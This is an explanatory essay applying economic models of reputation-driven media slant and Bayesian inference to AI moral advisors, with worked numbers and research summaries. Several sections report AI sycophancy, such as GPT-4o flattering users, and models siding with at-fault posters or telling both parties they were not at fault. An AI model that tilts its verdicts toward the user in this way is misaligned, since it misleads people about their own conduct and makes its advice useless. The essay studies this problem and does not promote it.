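# Why advisors judged by agreement tell audiences what they already believe, and what this means for AI moral judges

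## What does it mean to judge an advisor by agreement?

Judging an advisor by agreement means deciding how far to trust them partly by whether their advice fits what you already believe. People rely on advisors for many questions they cannot settle themselves. They read newspapers about events they did not see, consult experts in fields they never studied and, increasingly, ask AI models. In each case they have to work out both what the answer is and how far to trust its source. Economists have studied how being judged by agreement affects advisors who depend on their reputations, and philosophers have asked when a layperson can reasonably trust an expert. AI developers have run into a version of the same problem because they tune their models on people's reactions to the answers.

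A reader who cannot check a news report may judge it by whether it agrees with what they already believe. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares how three outlets began their stories about a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News reported that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fending off ambushes. The New York Times put the dead at "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site reported that commanders had no proof of their figure, and that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child. A reader in Ohio who cannot check these reports, but thinks the American army goes to great lengths to spare civilians, will doubt a paper that suggests it targets them. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* uses this example to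 explain a model by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which outlets that want to look accurate lean toward their readers' beliefs.

In one moral case, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner first, and asks an AI model whether the anger was out of line. The quarrel comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. Klem and Peters (2026) used it and many others like it to test AI models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The teenager cannot look up the answer either, and the forum's votes are only more opinions.

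How soon an audience can learn the truth depends on the topic. In weather and sports, the result is known quickly. On foreign wars, tax policy and global warming, Chicago Booth notes, the facts often emerge long after the report. Moral questions seem even harder to check. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting things right. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes this claim but resists the conclusion that everyone's moral judgment deserves equal trust. Even without such a check, people can have grounds to discount a moral opinion, for instance when those who hold it rely on false information or have money at stake. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think that profits from the slave trade had warped their opponents' judgment.

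So agreement is rarely the only clue. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, notes that a novice can also consider how well an expert argues against a rival, how many other experts concur, and what credentials the expert holds. A teenager with a one-line verdict from a chatbot has very little of this evidence, and agreement with prior opinion is likely to count most in such cases.

### The parts that the models share

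Economic models of advice mostly use the same six parts. An *advisor* reports on a question to an *audience* that knows less about it and judges the advisor.

| Part | What it is | The war | The quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | What the audience wants to know | Whom the troops killed | Who was in the wrong |
| Signal | The advisor's own imperfect evidence | What reporters saw and heard | What the story, and all the AI model has learned, point to |
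| Prior | What the audience believes, and how strongly, before it hears the advisor | The reader's view of the army | The teenager's view of the mother |
| Report | What the advisor tells the audience | The published story | The verdict |
| Reputation | The audience's current belief about how accurate the advisor is | Trust in the paper | Trust in the AI model |
| Check | A later event that shows the audience whether the report was right | An inquiry, perhaps years later | Probably nothing |

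Economists call the check *ex post feedback*. In the notation of Gentzkow and colleagues, the true answer θ is either L or R, and the advisor sees a signal s that matches θ with probability π, where π is above one half. The advisor then sends a report n, using a rule called a reporting strategy that turns signals into reports. If π = 0.75, an advisor who passes on the signal unchanged is right three times in four.

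An advisor can break that rule by distorting the evidence, either by reporting L after seeing R or by pretending to have seen nothing. Or the advisor can filter the evidence by passing on only some of what it contains. The Samarra stories could leave readers with opposite impressions even if none contained a false statement. Only Fox mentioned the eight captives and only Al Jazeera mentioned the hospital, while "at least 54" and "as many as 54" can describe the same count. An AI model answering the teenager can likewise distort by reversing the verdict, or filter by dwelling on the missing dinner and leaving out that a 15-year-old can make a sandwich.

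Two more terms describe the direction of a slant. *Conformity* is reporting something closer to the audience's prior than the advisor's own evidence warrants, and *exaggeration* is reporting something farther from it. Suppose the audience gives an accusation a 20% chance of being true, and the advisor's evidence supports 60%. A report of 40% is conformity, and a report of 80% is exaggeration. Agreement alone doesn't show a slant, because an advisor whose evidence also supports 20% can report 20% without slanting.

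### Updating a belief

The models assume, at least as a starting point, that audiences revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. As Goldman explains it, the size of the revision depends on how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The audience multiplies its prior odds by this ratio.

Say the reader in Ohio is 80% sure (odds of 4:1) that the dead at Samarra were mostly fighters. A newspaper that is right three times in four on such matters reports that they were mostly civilians. The newspaper had a 25% chance of reporting this if the reader is right and a 75% chance if the reader is wrong. Because the report is three times as likely if the reader is wrong, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, and the reader's confidence drops to about 57%. If the newspaper had reported mostly fighters, confidence would have risen to about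 92%. If the reader thought the newspaper was no more accurate than a coin toss, neither report would change the reader's confidence.

That calculation assumed the audience knew how accurate the paper was. Usually they are unsure, so one report changes their beliefs about both the world and the advisor. Chicago Booth gives the example of a news source that reports a sighting of Elvis in Central Park. Readers barely change their beliefs about Elvis, but they conclude that the source had poor information, poor judgment or some aim other than the truth, and its reputation falls.

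### How approval training works

With an AI model, the audience's opinion of the answers can also shape the advisor. A language model first learns to predict the next word in huge collections of text, and then learns from example answers how to respond to a request. After that, developers usually train it on people's preferences. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out in four steps:

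1. Raters, the people who score or compare answers, rank several answers to the same prompt.
2. Where several raters ranked the same answers, the developer merges their rankings, for example by majority.
3. The developer fits a *reward model* to the rankings. This is a second model that predicts how much raters would like any given answer and expresses the prediction as a score.
4. The developer tunes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

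For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, raters ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula commonly used for the fitting in step 3. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

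In one variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), developers tune the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Some developers also let an AI model do part of the rating. *Approval training* here means any training that makes a model more likely to give the answers that raters or users prefer. Developers usually reward other things too, such as correct solutions and safe behaviour. But within the four steps, whether an answer is right affects the model only through the raters' opinion of it. The tuning makes well-liked answers more common whether or not the model wants a good reputation, or wants anything at all.

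An *AI moral judge* is an AI model asked what is right or wrong in a case, either to advise a person or to grade another AI system. Such a model has an audience in training, in evaluation and in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes all three for GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. During training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In evaluation, a small group of trial users liked the new version, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the unease of some expert testers. In use, many people turned out to be asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. None of these audiences had an answer key for such advice, meaning a set of correct answers known independently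 of their own opinion.

### Whether there is a right answer to lean away from

To call a verdict slanted is to assume there was something it could have got right. Coyne shows how much depends on the raters' role. They may be extending the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public with a say in how the system behaves. A model that copies raters' shared mistakes has gone wrong if they were giving evidence about a moral fact, but if they have authority, the model is meant to follow them. Even then, it isn't entitled to apply a different rule to each user.

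We can talk about the right answer to a moral question without settling what makes it right. Readers who think no right answer exists can substitute the judgment people would reach after full reflection, knowing the facts and having heard both sides. The models work the same way under either reading. They require only that this answer can differ from what the audience thinks today, and most people can name a moral opinion of their own that they changed after reconsidering it.

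### Two ways for an AI moral judge to lean

Klem and Peters also put the quarrel over dinner to AI models from the other side. The mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with coworkers without cooking for her 15-year-old and a cousin. In their example, the mother and the teenager each receive the verdict "not at fault". This tilt toward whatever the person asking seems to believe is a *user-matching lean*, usually called sycophancy. Klem and Peters argue that favouring both sides requires inconsistent moral judgments. That is a little too strong for a single pair, since a fair judge might think that neither person behaved badly. This explanation is less plausible across many pairs, because the researchers chose conflicts in which the forum's voters had cleared one party, and the retold version comes from the party at fault.

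Goldman describes a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who is just as likely to echo another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. The echo then has a likelihood ratio of one, so by Bayes' rule it adds no evidence for the opinion, even if the reflector echoes only 80% or 40% of the time. Goldman was writing about experts who follow other experts, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI model that echoes its user. If a model tells everyone they are not at fault, the teenager who hears this should be exactly as confident of being blameless as before.

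A *rater-pool lean* is a fixed tilt toward the views common among the people who supplied the training scores, regardless of who is asking. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their pool was narrow. They hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons, only one contractor gave a rating.

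An experiment by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, shows that a model's behavior depends partly on who rates its training answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a common set of prompts on gender-related topics, then tuned separate copies of several models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Copies tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on a measure of emotional awareness than copies tuned on conservatives' ratings. Copies tuned on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity. These differences are modest, and neither measure is a moral verdict, but the design ties them to who did the rating. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that seven finished reward models, when scoring answers to opinion-survey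 questions, tended to match the same social groups better than others. That tilt could come from the text the models first learned from as well as from their raters.

A newspaper prints one story for all its readers, so it can lean only toward the readership as a whole. An AI assistant, as Timoneda points out, writes a separate answer for each user in private, and it can draw on whatever the user has revealed. It can therefore lean toward both its raters' views and the user's, and when those views differ, the two leans push its answer in opposite directions. They also need different tests. Telling the model the same quarrel from each side will expose a lean toward the user. But a model that has picked up from its raters the view that a parent owes a teenager a cooked dinner will pass this test, because it will blame the mother whoever tells the story.

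## Why do people think better of an advisor who agrees with them, and is it a mistake?

An advisor who contradicts you may know something you don't, or may be wrong. The surer you are of your own view, the more the contradiction looks like a mistake. So agreement is some evidence of quality, even to someone who only wants the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) bases its model of slanted news on this fact. Readers of the Elvis story reasoned the same way when they thought less of its source.

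### The inference in numbers

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that an act was wrong and asks an advisor about it. Half of all advisors are right 90% of the time, the other half are right 60% of the time, and the reader can't tell which kind this one is.

An advisor who is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance of calling the act wrong, either correctly (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or by mistake (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). For an advisor who is right 60% of the time, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. So if the advisor calls the act wrong, the chance that this is the better kind of advisor rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56), about 57%. If the advisor calls the act fine, it falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44), about 37%.

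Disagreement lowers the reader's opinion of the advisor by 13 points, while agreement raises it by only 7. Agreement has the smaller effect because the reader already expected it about 65% of the time, and an expected event is less informative than a surprising one.

The same arithmetic for readers with other priors gives this:

| Reader's prior that the act was wrong | Chance of the better advisor after "it was wrong" | Chance of the better advisor after "it was fine" |
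|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% | 37% |
| 99% | 60% | 21% |

The readers at 20% and 80% hear the same verdict from the same advisor, and neither makes an error of logic, yet they end up 20 points apart on how good the advisor is. A reader with no opinion either way learns nothing about the advisor from the verdict.

A reader who is 99% sure of their opinion treats an advisor's agreement or disagreement almost like proof that the advisor is right or wrong. If an inquiry later supplied that proof, the chance that the advisor is the better kind would move to exactly 60% if the advisor was right, or 20% if wrong. A person who feels certain uses their own opinion as an answer key, which works well if the opinion is correct.

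### Where the inference goes wrong

This reasoning depends on the reader's confidence being accurate. If people who feel 80% sure are right four times in five, favouring advisors who agree with them will, on average, lead them to better advisors. But if a reader happens to be wrong about the act, the 90% advisor will contradict them nine times in ten and the 60% advisor only six times in ten, so the reader will mark down the better advisor more often than the worse one.

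Readers can also easily count a disagreement twice. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that an act was wrong, and an advisor says "it was fine." The advisor's expected accuracy beforehand was 75%, the average of the two kinds, so the reader's confidence should drop to 57%, as it did for the Ohio reader of the Samarra story. That figure already allows for the possibility that the advisor is the weaker kind. A reader who counts the disagreement twice first uses it to lower the advisor's expected accuracy to 71%, then uses the lower accuracy to weigh the same report, and ends up 62% sure. Someone who does this with every unwelcome report will hold on to a false belief for longer than the evidence justifies.

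In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that you can't conclude that you are the better judge merely because someone disagrees with you. How far you should defer to them depends on how likely you thought, before working through the disputed question, that they would be right if you disagreed. If you had considered a friend your equal on this kind of question, you should give both opinions equal weight. But Elga does let you judge someone by whether they agree with you on related questions. For example, two friends, Ann and Beth, stand at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. Ann need not treat Beth as an equally good judge of it, because Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about many related questions.

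But Ann's opinions on the neighbouring questions may all share the same fault. Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang modelled this in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. In their model, people learn which sources to trust by comparing them, over many questions, with what they can work out for themselves. They do this correctly, except that their own reasoning has a small bias they don't know about. As a result, they overtrust like-minded sources, and can trust a slanted source on their own side more than an accurate neutral one.

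A made-up case shows how a small bias can do this. A reader's own moral reasoning is right 60% of the time but leans slightly toward condemnation, so the reader correctly judges 65% of wrong acts and 55% of acceptable ones. Half the acts are wrong. The reader knows the 60% figure but not about the lean. The reader compares three sources with their own conclusions over thousands of cases and works out how accurate each source must be to agree that often.

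| Source | Right when the act is wrong / fine | True accuracy | Agrees with the reader | Accuracy the reader infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward condemning | 95% / 55% | 75% | 57% | 85% |
| No lean | 80% / 80% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Leans toward excusing | 55% / 95% | 75% | 53% | 65% |

The reader infers a source's accuracy, q, from how often the source agrees with the reader's own reasoning. If that reasoning had no lean, the agreement rate would be 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), and the reader solves for q. The two slanted sources are equally accurate, but the reader thinks they are 20 points apart and ranks the condemning source above the most accurate one. Seeing more cases won't correct this, since the table already gives the long-run averages. The error grows as the reader's own reasoning gets weaker. If the reader were right only 55% of the time (60% on wrong acts, 50% on fine ones),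 with a lean of the same size, the inferred accuracies of the slanted sources would be 95% and 55%.

This is likely to happen with moral questions, because people have little besides their own reasoning to test an advisor against. Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). People who need moral advice don't know enough to tell whether it is correct, so they can't tell a real moral expert from a false one. Testing an advisor on cases where you feel certain, such as whether robbing a stranger at gunpoint is wrong, tells you little about whether they will be right about the hard cases, because nearly every advisor, good or bad, passes such a test.

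### A taste for agreeable news

There is a simpler explanation of why people favour those who agree with them, which is that they enjoy it. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. In their model a paper receives data d and prints news n. The difference between the two is the slant, s. A reader with belief b gets this much satisfaction from a paper that costs P:

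U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is what the reader would get from a free, unslanted paper that matched their belief. The number φ (phi) is how much the reader minds news that conflicts with the belief, and χ (chi) is how much the reader minds slant as such. A paper with no competitors maximises this satisfaction, since it can then charge for it. It prints a weighted average of belief and data:

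n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

Suppose readers believe the economy is growing by 3% and the data point to 1%. If they dislike slant and conflict with their beliefs equally, the newspaper's story will suggest 2% growth. If they dislike conflict three times as much as slant, it will suggest 2.5%. If they don't mind conflict at all, φ is zero and the newspaper will report the data without slant.

The two accounts differ on that last case. Mullainathan and Shleifer found that readers who want only accuracy get unslanted news, whether there is one paper or two. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that such readers can still get slanted news, because they judge a paper's accuracy by whether it agrees with what they already believe, and the paper slants its news to look accurate to them.

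The accounts also differ on the effects of competition. Under the taste model, if all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant, since both papers cater to that belief. If readers disagree, the papers divide up the audience and slant toward extreme positions, although someone who read both could combine them to get an unbiased picture. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect an independently owned rival to reduce slant in many cases, because its reports may expose a distortion, but they acknowledge that papers may still divide up an audience whose prior beliefs differ.

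For a single reader, the difference would be clearest once the reader learns whether a story is true. The reader then no longer needs agreement to estimate the story's accuracy, but may still like an agreeable story if they liked it for its own sake.

### Evidence on studies and news sources

Psychologists had noticed the pattern long before economists modelled it. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people to evaluate studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. As Gentzkow and Shapiro recount, people found the studies that supported their own position more "convincing" and "better done". Scientific training may not prevent this. Koehler reported in 1993 that scientists also rated experiments more highly for quality when the results fitted their own belief about a controversial issue.

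Surveys of news audiences show a similar pattern. In one that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reports, against less than 15% of liberals. More than 35% of liberals said the same of National Public Radio, against less than 20% of conservatives. In a 2002 Gallup poll of nine Islamic countries, people who felt more favourable toward the United States also rated CNN higher on qualities such as good analysis and wide coverage. The cause could run the other way, since watching CNN might make people like America more. So Gentzkow and Shapiro also used people's self-reported religiosity as a stand-in for their attitude to the US, and again found a strong correlation.

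Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that the death-penalty experiment, often cited as proof of confirmation bias, fits a rational reader just as well. On the ratings alone, they are right. If you have good reason to think that executions deter murder, a study finding the opposite probably does have something wrong with it. But we can't tell from the ratings whether people marked the studies down by the right amount, or whether they were inferring anything rather than just enjoying the studies whose conclusions they liked.

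### How people rate moral advice from AI

Most experiments on AI moral advice test the narrower question of whether people think a model's answers are good when they don't know who wrote them. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote one, and the other was the best the researchers could find among answers from 68 philosophy undergraduates. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, including which response they agreed with more and which author seemed more trustworthy.

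Participants picked GPT-4's passages more often than the students' on seven of the ten measures. Out of ten pairs, the average participant picked GPT-4 about three more times than the students for intelligence, about two more for agreement, and one or two more for trustworthiness and virtue. The other three measures, compassion, bias and emotion, showed no reliable difference. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the passages. Once the researchers told all the participants, 80% identified the machine's passages more often than not.

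In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared AI with an expert, a harder test than comparing it with undergraduates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 Americans first compared explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with those of ordinary people, and the model came out slightly ahead. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced.

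Some of the columns may have been in the model's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) raised this concern in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* and used 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release. As well as laypeople, they asked 69 business students and 17 experts (including academics, pastors and a rabbi), who had more practice with such questions. Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's in 57% of cases. Laypeople clearly preferred it (60%), but the results for experts (56%) and students (51%) were too close to an even split to show a preference.

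Knowing the source of advice also affects how people judge it. Meincke and colleagues asked a separate group, before they had seen any advice, whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI like ChatGPT, and 73% chose the human. Among people who saw both answers and judged which was more useful, 53% chose the human's when the answers were labelled and 46% when they weren't, so the labels raised the human's share by about 7 percentage points. Some of the drop from 73% to 53% may come from the change of question, since the first group was asked whom they would rather hear from.

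In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 230 people to judge yes-or-no verdicts and justifications from either other people or models of the GPT-3.5 family. One author was at Google DeepMind, and the models were years out of date when the study appeared. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five, participants agreed more with the models than with the humans, although the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two models. On questions with no moral content, they agreed more with the humans.

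Participants also guessed the source of each justification, and they tended to agree less with those they thought a machine had written. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, and it may be, but participants' beliefs about the source weren't randomly assigned. A person who found a justification repellent might have concluded for that reason that a machine wrote it. That person would again be inferring an answer's quality from whether they agreed with it, and then using its quality to guess the author.

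### Advice about your own quarrels

In all of these studies, people judged advice about other people's problems, and the researchers did not deliberately vary whether the answers agreed with the participant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did vary this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, whose three experiments had 2,405 participants in total.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum described earlier, then read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, explains that GPT-4o wrote the agreeing replies, then rewrote them in the same style to reach the forum's verdict. This makes it much harder to attribute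 the results to how well the replies were written. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who were told they were in the right rated the quality of the replies 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the chatbot's ability about 8% more and its integrity about 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. These differences are modest, as we would expect if people were inferring the advisor's accuracy from its agreement with them. In the worked example, the advisor's expected accuracy is 77% after it agrees and 71% after it disagrees.

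The advice also changed how people saw the quarrel. In the live chats, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were roughly two to three times as large in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had heard agreement.

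The experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so it was as one-sided as the agreeable one. This makes it hard to measure how much harm flattery does, because excessive criticism may account for some of the gap. But the comparison is close to ideal for testing whether agreement makes an advisor look better. We can't tell from the experiments why agreement worked. Participants may have inferred that a chatbot with the right answer must be a good one, or may just have liked hearing that answer. In their comments, they called the agreeable chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they used those words for the critical one. This suggests that they weren't aware of choosing comfort over accuracy, but people often make that choice without realizing it.

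In one of the two experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they were told a person had written, especially for moral integrity. Because the labels were assigned at random, this is better evidence of a preference for human advisors than the guesses in the moral Turing test. But participants who thought they were reading an AI's reply were just as swayed by it.

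Cheng and colleagues tested how often models give this kind of agreement without being instructed to. They gave 11 models, released in 2025 or earlier, 2,000 quarrels in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The forum sided with the poster in none, but only because the researchers selected the cases that way, and its voters' verdicts aren't necessarily correct.

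### An advisor who shares your values and rejects your answer

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that people don't always prefer the advisor who reaches their own conclusion, so agreement on the verdict isn't all that matters. They had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a standard questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors.

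One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. For a participant whose questionnaire puts caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommends the party because being there shows that you care. A second also recommends the party, but because going displays competence and helps your reputation. The third recommends staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. Each advisor kept to its pattern through all eight dilemmas, and after each dilemma participants chose which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar one.

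Participants chose the advisor who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. The advisor who matched them on both counts got 31%, and the one who matched only the decision got 29%. The most informative comparison is between the two advisors who argued from the participant's own values, since they differed only in what they recommended. The one who recommended the opposite decision led by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 13.7. Between the two who recommended the participant's own decision, shared values made no detectable difference. So participants liked a case for the other option made in terms they already accepted, and weren't simply drawn to any advisor who talked about their values.

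This is a serious counterexample to the idea that people just want advisors to agree with them, but it is less clear that it contradicts the idea that people infer quality from agreement. "The opposite decision" here means the opposite of the one the questionnaire pointed to. Park and colleagues used the value scores to build the advisors, not to predict what each participant would have decided, and plenty of people who value friendship would stay home before a big presentation. The researchers also kept only dilemmas that seemed open to reasonable disagreement. Many people's priors on such questions are probably near 50%, and the table of priors above shows that agreement is then almost no evidence of an advisor's accuracy.

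Weak priors would explain indifference, though, and participants weren't indifferent. A likely reason is that they were choosing whom to ask rather than judging who was right. An advisor who reliably backs the option you already favour will never change your decision, so there is little point in asking them, however accurate they are. You might learn something you missed from one who starts from what you care about and finds a reason to choose the other option. Park and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that they measured choices and not whether anyone reconsidered.

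The preference didn't last. When participants picked advisors for new tasks without seeing the answers in advance, the balance between the two advisors who shared their values shifted by 12.9 points toward the one who also matched their decision, and no advisor was reliably ahead. Participants chose to have no advisor 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. It makes sense to care more about an advisor's decisions when you can no longer overrule them, but the tasks and the information had also changed, so the study can't show why the preference shifted.

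People in the quarrel experiments had much more to lose from a contrary answer than someone weighing a party against a presentation, because the verdict was about their own behaviour and disagreement meant they were at fault. They probably also began fairly sure of their side. On both the inference account and the taste account, agreement should count most in these conditions.

### What a high rating can tell you about moral skill

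People's agreement with advice can be evidence that the advice is good. They can recognise a good argument they couldn't have come up with, just as a student can follow a proof they would never have found. The experts in the study by Meincke and colleagues thought about ethics for a living and rated GPT-4's advice about as highly as Appiah's. If the advice had been foolish, many of them would surely have noticed.

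A rating reflects both how sound an answer is and other things that please the rater, including agreement and style. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, the overall quality score averaged ten questions, one of which was "Which response do you agree with more?" GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer than the students', and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its writing style. GPT-4o used more moral and positive words than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead, according to The Decoder. In the moral Turing test, Garcia and colleagues had a model shorten the answers of the older of their two models and add typing errors. Participants then no longer agreed more with the machine than with the humans in the hardest dilemmas.

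When raters choose between answers to produce training data, they may favor answers they already agree with as well as answers that show skill, and the reward model can learn both preferences. Ratings would measure skill better if they came from people who initially disagreed with the answer, since prior agreement couldn't explain a high rating.

Some faults don't show in a single answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models, like people, preferred doing nothing to acting in hard moral cases, but more strongly. The models also had a systematic bias in answering yes-or-no questions that people didn't have. Someone who rates one well-written answer out of seven can't detect that bias, because it only shows when you ask the same question in two wordings and compare the replies.

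## Why would an advisor who wants to look accurate slant its reports?

A newspaper that wants to look accurate has a reason to agree with its readers, but readers can work this out. Once they expect the newspaper to agree with them, its agreement should impress them less. Gentzkow and Shapiro modeled where this process settles, assuming that readers want only the truth and newspapers want only a reputation for accuracy.

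### The set-up

Suppose a city's newspapers are investigating whether the mayor took a bribe. Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The mayor is either guilty or innocent. Readers believe in the mayor's guilt with probability θ (theta), which is their prior.
2. A newspaper gathers evidence. A share λ (lambda) of newspapers are perfect: they always discover the truth and always print it. The rest are ordinary, and their evidence points to the right answer with probability π, whether the mayor is guilty or innocent. Each newspaper knows which kind it is, but readers don't.
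3. The newspaper prints "guilty" or "innocent". An ordinary newspaper can print either, whatever its evidence.
4. With probability μ (mu), readers learn the truth from some other source. This is the check.
5. Readers revise their belief that the newspaper is perfect. The higher this belief, the more the newspaper earns in future.

In the examples below, readers are 70% sure of guilt (θ = 0.7), ordinary newspapers are right 80% of the time (π = 0.8), and one newspaper in ten is perfect (λ = 0.1). The model requires θ to lie between one half and π, which means readers lean toward guilt, but an honest report from an ordinary newspaper could still change their minds.

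### Why honesty fails when nobody can check

In the first case, readers never learn the truth, so μ is zero. Since readers are 70% sure of guilt, they expect a perfect newspaper to print "guilty" 70% of the time. An honest ordinary newspaper would print it only 62% of the time, because it would correctly report a guilty mayor with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and wrongly accuse an innocent one with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. It would print "innocent" the other 38% of the time, compared with 30% for a perfect newspaper.

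An ordinary newspaper that reports honestly therefore surprises its readers more often than a perfect one would, which makes them suspect that it is ordinary. If readers expect honesty, an "innocent" headline lowers their belief that the newspaper is perfect from 10% to 8.1%, while a "guilty" headline raises it to 11.1%. An ordinary newspaper with evidence of the mayor's innocence would thus look better if it printed "guilty".

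But ordinary newspapers can't all print "guilty" every time. If they did, only a perfect newspaper would ever print "innocent", so readers would treat that headline as proof of perfection, and every ordinary newspaper would want to print it. The situation is stable only when both headlines are equally good for a newspaper's reputation, so that no newspaper gains by changing what it does. Economists call this an equilibrium. Here it requires ordinary newspapers to print "guilty" exactly as often as perfect ones, 70% of the time.

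To get from 62% to 70%, an ordinary newspaper has to misreport some of the 38% of cases in which its evidence points to innocence. The share is 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%. Gentzkow and Shapiro's general formula for the share of contrary evidence that an ordinary newspaper misreports is:

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

The top line is the difference between how often the two kinds of newspaper would print the expected answer if both were honest. The bottom line is how often an ordinary newspaper's evidence contradicts what its readers believe.

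An ordinary newspaper could reach 70% in other ways, such as ignoring its evidence and printing "guilty" at random seven times in ten. With no chance of a check, that is an equilibrium too. Gentzkow and Shapiro focus on the most informative equilibrium, in which the newspaper never misreports evidence that agrees with its readers, because even a tiny chance of a check rules out the others.

The slant makes the newspaper more accurate when readers are right and less accurate when they are wrong. If the mayor is guilty, an ordinary newspaper now prints the correct answer 84% of the time, up from 80%. If the mayor is innocent, it does so only 63% of the time.

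### What makes the slant larger or smaller

This table gives the share of contrary evidence that an ordinary newspaper misreports when nobody can check:

| Readers' prior | Newspaper right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 70% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| 75% | 29% | 17% | 9% |
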